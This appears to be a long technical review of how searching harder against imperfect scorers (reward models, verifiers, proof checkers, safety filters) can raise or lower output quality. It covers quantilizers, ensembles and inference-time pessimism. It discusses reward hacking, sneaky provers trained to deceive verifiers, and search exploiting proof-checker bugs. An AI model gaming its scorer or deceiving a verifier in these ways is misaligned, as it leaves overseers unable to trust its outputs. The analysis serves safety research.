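In September 2026, OpenAI used this kind of checking in a search by about 10,000 AI agents, which worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The agents proved that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force, with speeds growing without limit. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI formulated the results fully in Lean. We can't tell from a single run how much the number of agents mattered, but with the checker, OpenAI could run a search this large without making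 a false result more likely.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, depended even more on machine checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. Versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026), too long for any human referee to check in a reasonable time. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge developed it with Anthropic's model Claude over months of guided work, so it is weaker evidence about large numbers of independent attempts.

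Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the resulting proof. Using more than one kernel matters because kernels are programs and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how AI agents had recently found flaws in Lean's own kernel. A large enough search could exploit such a flaw just as best-of-n exploits a reward model's errors, and any accepted proof of a false theorem must depend on one. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The software that runs them could still have bugs, but to let a false theorem through, those bugs would have to affect several differently built checkers in the same way.

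### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A proof checker can't verify that the theorem in the code is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but someone might formalize it as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ." Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false.

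That mistake is fairly harmless because the statement has no valid proof, so the search would find nothing. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such number exists. A search would find a proof almost immediately, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

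For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof, as part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts had reviewed the statement, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

Lean code released with a paper may not cover the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with code don't state the paper's main theorem in Lean, and OpenAI had not said that they did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

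Even a statement of the right theorem can be hard to check when it depends on many new definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most complicated ones. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

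## What the cases share and where they differ

A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. The other scorers only estimate quality or measure a proxy for it, so searching for the highest score tends to find outputs that score higher than they should. A few simple models of this effect show when more search should help or hurt.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose someone wins a raffle and can pick any one prize. One prize is worth 10, and the person's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 1. All the others are worth 1, but they are harder to judge, so those estimates have a standard deviation of 4. The errors follow a normal distribution and average zero, so the person doesn't consistently overrate any particular prize. Picking the prize with the highest estimate gives these results:

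| Poor prizes in the raffle | Highest estimate among them, on average | Chance of picking a poor prize | Average value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | over 99% | 1.0 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, because a high estimate is more likely to contain an upward error. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

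The picks get worse as the raffle grows for two separate reasons. The poor prizes are harder to judge than the good one, and every added prize is poor. If all the prizes were equally hard to judge and each new batch contained the same share of good ones, a bigger raffle would lead to better picks.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

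| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects upward errors | The raffle |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in unusual conditions, where the score no longer tracks the goal | Tree search in Atari games that reaches unfamiliar positions |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal | Padding answers because informative answers tend to be long |
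| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | An opponent that leads a Go program into positions it misjudges |

Some writers on AI safety use the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. A powerful search for high scores will favor outputs whose scores most exceed their value to people.

### Why disappointment is not decline

The optimizer's curse means that the selected output is worse than its score suggests. It doesn't follow that the output is worse than one from a smaller search. Suppose that a score is the sum of an output's quality and an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an output with a given score is then

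expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality.

If V = 1, E = 3 and both averages are zero, the best of 10 samples has an average score of 3.1 and an average quality of 0.8. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 6.5 and 1.6. Quality doubles even though the gap between score and quality grows from 2.3 to 4.9.

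The gap can still mislead people about whether a change is worth making. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score well. Suppose a change lowers performance by one point, and the measurement error is normal, with a standard deviation of one point. A system that keeps a change only if the measurement shows an improvement will keep this one 16 percent of the time. When it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average, so a loss of one point looks like a gain of about half a point.

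True quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant, in which selection finds answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They interpret the smaller losses with larger reward models as a sign that those models handle unfamiliar answers better.

### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

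Dalal and colleagues nevertheless derive a limit on useful search from normally distributed noise alone. Their model has one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ.

The highest of m such errors averages roughly σ × √(2 log m), where log is the natural logarithm. The best-looking wrong candidate therefore gets a bonus of about σ × √(2 log(n − 1)), while the correct candidate, being alone in its group, gets none. The bonus equals the quality gap when

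Δ = σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the limit:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

If the gap is as large as the noise, the limit is between two and three candidates. The limit rises to about eight if the gap is twice the noise, and to about 91 if it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the scorer would allow a much larger search. Dalal and colleagues use the formula to explain why wider beams helped with a process reward model but not with perplexity. However, they measured neither Δ nor σ in those experiments, so the results are compatible with the formula but don't test it.

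They describe a single correct candidate as the hardest case for search, and the limit as conservative. But assuming only one candidate is correct is enough to produce the decline. When n is 1, the only candidate is the correct one, so the model is always right. Every candidate added after that is wrong, so accuracy can only fall, both below and above the limit.

Real sampling adds correct candidates as well as wrong ones. The table compares the two assumptions for a quality gap of twice the noise, where the formula gives a limit of about eight candidates:

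| Candidates | Accuracy with exactly one correct candidate | Accuracy if each candidate has a 10% chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 50% |
| 100 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 99% |

When the share of correct candidates is fixed, accuracy keeps rising far beyond the supposed limit. Even in the middle column, selection is better than a random pick at every size. A random pick from 1,000 candidates would be right only 0.1 percent of the time.

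The assumption of a single correct candidate suits some searches better than others. Beam search over tokens doesn't draw independent samples, and a wider beam adds openings with lower probability under the model. If those openings are also worse, the share of good candidates falls as the beam widens. But in Dalal and colleagues' experiments, the program sampled its candidates, so a fixed share of good candidates is the more natural assumption for each path.

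Yano and colleagues analysed best-of-n with a fixed share of correct answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and right answers score higher on average, accuracy approaches 100 percent as n grows, but more slowly than coverage does. In the example with 100 candidates, coverage is above 99.99 percent while accuracy is 92 percent.

Accuracy rises and then falls only if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

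n = exp(Δ² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

Here Δ is the difference between the average scores, and σ_w and σ_c are the spreads of the wrong and correct answers' scores. This resembles the formula from Dalal and colleagues, but it uses the difference between the two spreads in place of the noise. If the spreads are equal, there is no limit, however noisy the scorer is. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the number of samples at which accuracy peaks.

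### Accuracy at the top of the score range

Iyengar proves a more general result that doesn't require normal distributions. As n grows, the highest score in the pool moves toward the top of the range, so the accuracy of best-of-n depends on how often outputs with scores that high are correct. Iyengar calls this share the local precision. If it approaches a limit as the score nears the top of the range, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows.

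Suppose half of the candidates are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The other half are wrong, with scores that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2.

| Score | Share of candidates with this score that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.5% |

Correct answers have a higher average score, but almost all of the very high scores belong to wrong answers. When the highest-scoring answer is chosen, accuracy rises from 50 percent with one sample to 59 percent with three, then falls to 47 percent with 10, 11 percent with 100 and 0.3 percent with 1,000. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one scores higher 67 percent of the time, so a test on such pairs would make the scorer look useful. It does help when choosing between two or three answers, but with 100 it is much less accurate than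 picking at random.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves a similar result for a scorer with seven possible scores, from 0 to 6. If a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, more samples never lower accuracy. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) extend this to other shapes of the curve that relates quality to score. They show that the accuracy of best-of-n, as n grows, never has more turning points than that curve. For example, if the chance of being correct rises with the score and then falls, accuracy can rise and fall at most once.

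A search with n samples depends mainly on the top 1/n of the score range. Gui and colleagues show that if two scorers differ only in how they score the top 0.1 percent of outputs, their accuracy with 10 samples differs by at most one percentage point. With 1,000 samples, the difference can be large.

In one experiment, the highest-scored answers caused a decline in accuracy. A reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. With both the questions and the answers as input, accuracy did not clearly decline as the number of samples grew, and the highest-scored 1 percent of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than the average answer. With only the answers as input, accuracy peaked at four samples and was 6 points lower at 256, and the highest-scored 1 percent were 3.1 points less accurate than average. Replacing the question with a placeholder mostly removed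 the decline, so the unusual input format may have mattered more than the missing information.

Such failures were rare across 65 further combinations of task and reward model, and all of them occurred in code generation. Yano and colleagues found declines more often, but they used 10,000 answers per problem, while these combinations used only 32. A pool of 32 answers is too small to reveal a fault in the top 0.1 percent of scores.

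### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors can also make the highest scores unreliable, even if the scorer errs just as often on good outputs as on bad ones. Extreme values quickly become rare in a normal distribution, where fewer than 1 percent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, for example, 75 percent of the values above 10 are also above 11.

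Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and being correct adds one point to the score. The rest of the score is random error with the same distribution for right and wrong outputs. The table gives the chance that an output with a given score is correct, for three kinds of error:

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
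| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. With Laplace error, the probability density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional point of error. With power-law error, it falls as 1/x⁴ for a large error x. To score 100, a wrong output needs an error of 100 and a correct one needs 99. Under a power law, these errors are almost equally likely, so the score gives hardly any evidence about whether the output is correct.

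Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality. With normally distributed errors, the quality of best-of-n outputs approaches the best possible. With Laplace errors it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average of plain samples. That fall can be slow to appear. In their simulations with one mildly heavy-tailed error, quality improved steadily up to 512 samples, although the theory predicts a later decline.

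In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result for quality without an upper limit. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, selecting ever higher scores gives ever higher quality. If the errors have heavy tails and quality has sufficiently lighter tails, selecting ever higher scores ends up no better than not selecting at all. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), earlier work also identified a "strong" form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation makes the outcome worse.

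It isn't clear that reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. They tested one model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, which hardly resemble real answers. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and those scores looked approximately normal.

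Heavy tails also can't explain the worst results from best-of-n. If the error is independent of quality, outputs above any score threshold are at least as good on average as all outputs, so selection can't do worse than plain sampling. But selecting GSM8K solutions with the OASST reward model did worse than plain sampling at 8,192 samples, so the error must have depended on the quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models probably violate their independence assumption.

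A scorer's errors can also depend on quality by varying more for bad outputs, which can do great damage even if the errors are normally distributed. Gui and colleagues show that, as n grows, the quality of best-of-n then approaches that of the outputs with the most variable errors. If those are the worst outputs, the search ends up selecting them. In one simulation where quality declined for this reason, the scorer's rank accuracy was still 82.8 percent.

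### Bad modes and errors in a reward

The optimizer's curse applies less well to searching for a language model's most probable text. A reward model estimates quality, so better training should bring its scores closer to what people want. A language model estimates how often a text occurs, which is different from how good the text is. Its most probable text can therefore be bad even if the model estimates every probability correctly.

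The two problems overlap in practice, because faulty learning also contributes to some bad modes, such as the loops that small reasoning models get stuck in. In both cases, the result of a thorough search depends on the quality of the highest-scoring outputs.

The search method determines how easily a program finds bad outputs that the model scores highly. The Guanaco chat model typically gives one empty answer in 400,000 samples, so a program that draws 100 samples and returns the most probable one will draw an empty answer in only about one run in 4,000. Exact search returns the empty answer whenever it is the most probable output. Best-of-n can therefore be fairly safe with a scorer that would be useless under exact search.

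The next table compares the main cases. A smaller budget helped mainly where quality had fallen, not where it had only levelled off.

| Scorer | Search method | Effect of searching harder | Source of the error | Did a better scorer help? | Did a smaller budget help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model's probability | Beam search, exact search | Quality fell, often to empty translations | Short or copied texts were more probable than good translations | Yes, with length corrections or cleaner data | Yes |
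| Language model's probability on open-ended text | Greedy decoding, beam search, exact search | Loops and empty answers | Self-reinforcing repetition, junk in the training data, faulty learning | Partly; larger models looped less | Yes, when sampling replaced search |
| Learned translation metric | Reranking, minimum Bayes risk | Human ratings rose with some metrics and fell with others | Metrics overrated unrelated sentences and wrong numbers | Yes | Not measured |
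| Image or video scorer | Best-of-n | One quality improved at the expense of another, or quality levelled off | The scorer measured a single aspect or tracked quality weakly | Yes | Little |
| Reward model or mathematics verifier | Best-of-n | Steady gains, or a rise followed by a fall | Some wrong answers got very high scores | Often | Yes, where quality fell |
| Process reward or value model | Step-level beam search | Early gains, then less benefit than from plain sampling | The scorer discarded valid partial solutions or overrated bad ones | Yes, when its training suited the generator | Yes, on easy problems |
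| Software tests | Resampling until a program passes | Success levelled off | Wrong programs passed | Yes, in theory: fewer wrong acceptances raise the ceiling | Only if wrong answers are costly |
| Majority vote | Many independent samples | Accuracy levelled off | The most common answer was wrong | Yes, when a checker weighted the votes | No |
| Value estimates in Atari games | Tree search | Scores often fell | The agent overrated unfamiliar positions | Yes | Yes, when the agent played without search |
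| Go network | Tree search | Much stronger play, except against specially trained opponents | Self-play had not covered some positions | Partly; new opponents found other weaknesses | No |
| Lean's proof checker | Any | More proofs, without more false acceptances | The formal statement may be wrong, or the checker may have a bug | Independent checkers protect against bugs | No |

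## Selection rules that limit the damage

Developers rarely have a scorer as reliable as a proof checker, but some selection rules, such as best-of-n with a modest n, limit how often the scorer's errors reach users.

### A limit on the number of samples

Let B be any set of outputs, such as all answers that contain an invented fact, and let p be the chance that a single plain sample falls in B. Best-of-n can return an output from B only if at least one of its n samples is in B, and the chance of that is at most p + p + … + p = np.

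Best-of-n therefore makes any kind of output at most n times as likely, whatever scorer is used. If plain sampling produces an output once in a million draws, best-of-n with n = 100 returns it less than once in 10,000 requests, even if the scorer always ranks it first. The limit applies only to frequency, and a service that answers a million requests could still return that output about 100 times instead of once. The limit also does little against common errors.

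Exact search has no such limit, because it always returns the highest-scoring output, however rare that output is. Beam search also returns the same text on every run, and its width doesn't cap how much more often it returns an output than sampling would. In the earlier example, a translation model copied its source sentence with a probability of 0.0074. If a beam of 20 keeps that copy to the end, the program always returns it, 135 times as often as sampling would.

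Adding the model's log-probability to a reward score doesn't restore the limit on harm. *When to use quantilization* points out that a program maximising the combined score still tends to settle on one fixed choice, and nothing bounds the harm it can do.

Selecting at every step also weakens the limit, because the increases in probability multiply across steps. Suppose a bad solution needs an unlikely move at each of ten steps, each with a 1 in 16 chance. Plain sampling produces it about once in a trillion attempts. If a program draws 16 candidates at each step and the verifier always scores the bad move highest, the chance is 64 percent per step and 1.2 percent overall. Best-of-16 over complete solutions draws the same number of steps but can raise the chance at most 16-fold.

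### Quantilizers

Best-of-n uses one number, n, to set both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. In *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a rule that sets them separately. A quantilizer ranks plain samples by score, keeps the top fraction q, and returns one of those at random.

A program can do this with m samples by choosing at random among the best qm. On average, mp of the samples are in the bad set B, and each has at most a 1/(qm) chance of being returned, so the chance of a bad output is at most p/q. Drawing more samples makes the ranking more precise without raising this limit.

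The table applies the rule to the Bern translations, assuming many samples. The sentence about snow has the highest score and a 2 percent chance of being drawn under plain sampling.

| Fraction kept (q) | Largest possible increase | Chance of the snow sentence | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 1-fold | 2% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4% | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 5-fold | 10% | 8.3 |
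| 0.1 | 10-fold | 20% | 7.8 |
| 0.02 | 50-fold | 100% | 3.0 |

Best-of-n reaches at most about 7.4 on this example. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same tenfold limit as best-of-10, but its outputs score higher, ranking on average at the 95th percentile compared with the 91st for best-of-10. Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit achieves a higher average score.

The limit also applies to expected costs. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected cost of the plain distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. This is only reassuring if the plain distribution is fairly safe. Repeated decisions are another weakness, for the same reason as in step-by-step search. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes costs are independent.

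*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the score. It holds if the score can miss any amount of harm but only a limited amount of benefit. If the score can also miss unlimited benefit, the good average of plain samples may come from a few excellent outputs that the selection drops, and only plain sampling has a guarantee.

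Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the score on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was the only task that met the guarantee's conditions. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so imperfect imitation may explain part of the result.

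### Choosing n from labeled data

A developer can also measure where quality peaks and stop there. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, does this using outputs scored by both a reward model and a trusted measure of quality. It replaces each reward model score with its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Since best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, HedgeTune can calculate the average quality for any n without running the search. It then finds the n where the slope of that average is zero.

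Suppose that true quality equals u up to rank c, and that every output above c is worthless. Average quality is then n/(n + 1) × cⁿ⁺¹. The best n is 4 if the top 5 percent of outputs are worthless, and 9 or 10 if only the top 1 percent are. Making worthless outputs five times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the best number of samples.

The quality curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one, whatever the true quality looks like. For example, if the correct answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score and those in the top 0.1 percent, best-of-n is right 40 percent of the time with one sample, 60 percent with four, 5 percent with 50 and 99 percent with 5,000. A search for a point where the slope is zero can stop at the wrong place on such a curve.

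They also tuned two softer versions of best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring sample. It can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of μ + 1, which is also the average number of samples. Its KL divergence from plain sampling is less than 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average score, so it can stand in for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty while using little compute. It doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself, since quality still rose and then fell as μ grew.

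Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is random at λ = 0 and becomes ordinary best-of-n at very large λ. If scores run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ)) times as likely as it is in a single draw. With n = 100 and λ = 2, that limit is about 7, compared with 100 for ordinary best-of-n.

When Khalaf and colleagues made their artificial reward model misleading for the top 5 percent of outputs, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ got about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained reward models, soft best-of-n kept quality at its peak as n grew. If a reward model was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero.

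*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit for choosing harmless answers from a small language model, with another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. In the paper's theory, softening has no advantage when the reward model makes no errors.

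All of these methods need trusted labels for tuning, which could come from a stronger model that needs too much compute to run on every request. The labels also have to cover the highest scores. Of 1,000 labeled outputs, only ten are in the top 1 percent, the range that matters most at n = 100. A value of n that is best on average can also be too large for some requests.

### Inference-time pessimism

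Huang and colleagues analysed how far best-of-n can fall short of a good way of answering. Up to constant factors, the shortfall is at most

R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √n × ε

R is the highest possible reward, and ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on plain samples. C measures how far the good way of answering departs from plain sampling. If that way of answering picks evenly among the best answers, and one in 20 plain samples is such an answer, C is 20.

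The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term follows from the n-fold limit. Selection can make samples with large errors at most n times as common, so it can raise the average squared error at most n-fold and the typical error at most √n-fold. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a typical error of 0.05, the second term is 0.2 at 16 samples and 1 at 400, where the guarantee is no longer useful because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues constructed examples in which the shortfall does grow at about this rate.

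Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, limits selection with a separate setting, β:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers is exactly 1. This quantity is an answer's weight.
3. Draw new answers one at a time, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by (R − λ)/β, the largest weight possible.
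4. Return the first accepted answer. If the program accepts none of n answers, return one more plain sample.

In the Bern example, with β = 0.5 and a large n, the cutoff is 5.54. The good translation scores 8 and has a weight of 4.9, and the snow sentence scores 9 and has a weight of 6.9. All other translations score below the cutoff. The program therefore returns the good translation 86 percent of the time and the snow sentence 14 percent of the time, for an average quality of 8.2. Best-of-100 returned the snow sentence 87 percent of the time.

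For any fixed β, Huang and colleagues prove a minimum level of quality for the method that holds for every sufficiently large n. They describe this as performance that "does not degrade" with n, but quality can still fall toward the minimum if it starts above it, and the minimum can be low if β is wrong. With β at 0.02 or less, the program in the Bern example eventually returns only the snow sentence, which is worse than plain sampling. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

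In practice, the method's accuracy rarely fell as n grew. The method helped most with the weak reward model OASST. On GSM8K problems with the generator Phi-3-Mini, it raised accuracy by 0.9 percent relative to plain sampling, while best-of-n with 8,192 samples lowered it by 5.6 percent. With the stronger ArmoRM, best-of-n did about as well as the new method, gaining 13.1 percent compared with 12.4 percent. These figures use the best β for each case, which favors the new method, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

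### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues consider this method too cautious because it limits all departures from plain sampling, including good ones. They instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unlike the reward model's training data. To detect these, they train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training examples, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the score.

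They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on three collections. The table shows accuracy at 512 samples, with OASST as the reward model:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, though accuracy was still slightly below its peak of 82.6 percent. On the other two tests, the program did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. Much of the benefit there seems to come from avoiding a bad reward model, so the results don't show how much the penalty would help with a good one. The penalty could also make a program reject a correct but unusual solution. The main experiments tested one small generator.

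### Ensembles of reward models

Comparing scores from several reward models can reveal errors in individual models if they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average or the minimum, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

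Suppose a wrong answer scores 10 from one model and 4 from each of the other four, while a right answer scores 5 from all five. The averages are 5.2 and 5, so averaging selects the wrong answer. The minimums are 4 and 5, so taking the minimum selects the right one. A strong enough penalty for disagreement also selects the right answer. But if all five models give the wrong answer a 10, all three rules select it.

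Coste and colleagues tested this with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, using a much larger reward model to measure true quality. With accurate labels, all three rules improved the final quality by about 30 percent over a typical single model. When the researchers mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, the improvement reached about 75 percent. The minimum and the disagreement penalty showed no decline at large n in either case, but averaging declined with the mislabeled data. Ensembles also helped when the individual reward models were larger or had more training data.

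The five models shared the same original network and the same wrong labels, so they could easily have learned some of the same errors, like the language-model judges with correlated mistakes. In a later study cited by Aminian and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it. Models with different training data or different original networks might share fewer errors, but they would cost more to train.

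### Verifiers trained on deceptive solutions

Another approach is to find and correct a verifier's errors during training, before anyone relies on its scores. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier rated highly. To earn a reward, these solutions also had to be correct when the prover played a helpful role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers trained the next round's verifier on solutions from all earlier provers, including the deceptive ones.

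Over successive rounds, new sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool the verifier. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing resisted all attacks after the first round, each lasting up to 8,000 training steps. Some attacks still fooled a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing until the fifth round. The researchers also had verifiers choose from pools in which exactly half of the solutions were correct. Later verifiers chose correct solutions more often, so the improvement in best-of-n didn't come only from better provers.

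Training became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check within 45 seconds, but it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to get the right answer.

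This kind of training requires problems with known answers, and a model that resists a few attacks may still be vulnerable to others, as the retrained KataGo was to new attacks. Kirchner and colleagues describe their tests as far from complete.

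## What this means for adding search to a model that seems aligned

Developers often judge whether a model is aligned (behaves as people want) by reading samples of its output. They judge a reward model by whether it agrees with people about ordinary outputs. Search then selects outputs with scores near the top of the range, and these tests include very few of those. How well the test results still apply depends on the kind of search.

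### How far a clean test carries over

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 answers and finds none that are harmful. The true rate of harmful answers could still be 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a clean test would occur 5 percent of the time. Best-of-n can return a harmful answer only if at least one of its n samples is harmful, so at that rate best-of-16 would return one in at most 0.5 percent of cases, and best-of-1,000 in at most 26 percent. The clean test sets no such limit for exact search.

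A developer would need about 300,000 samples, none of them harmful, to show that best-of-100 returns a harmful answer less than once in 1,000 requests. Even that many would be enough only if the test requests resemble real ones and the developer recognises every harmful answer.

A reward model's agreement with people is weaker evidence. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true goal under that behavior, and optimizing the score is reward hacking if the true goal then fares worse than it did under the ordinary behavior. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes under human driving, but a policy that pursues speed can still do worse than human drivers. Because the definition requires this correlation, finding one can't rule out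 reward hacking.

### Search with a safety check

Developers can have a safety filter reject harmful candidates before a reward model ranks the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested this arrangement in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, with 714 requests from collections used to provoke harmful answers. They drew 256 answers to each request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and ranked the rest with the Beaver reward model. A separate classifier judged whether the selected answers were harmful.

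As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of harmful selections rose from 9.1 to 13.4 percent. In nearly 90 percent of the harmful cases at 256 candidates, a safe answer had also passed the filter, but Beaver scored a harmful one higher. When the researchers replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and changed nothing else, the share fell to 6.8 percent, so search made that system safer. Because both systems used the same filter, testing the filter alone could not have distinguished them.

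Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a simulated robot that samples several short sequences of movements, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. They added errors to the predictions, for example by misplacing objects by about 10 centimeters in each direction. The table gives averages over 60 test cases:

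| Predictions used for selection | Sequences sampled | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

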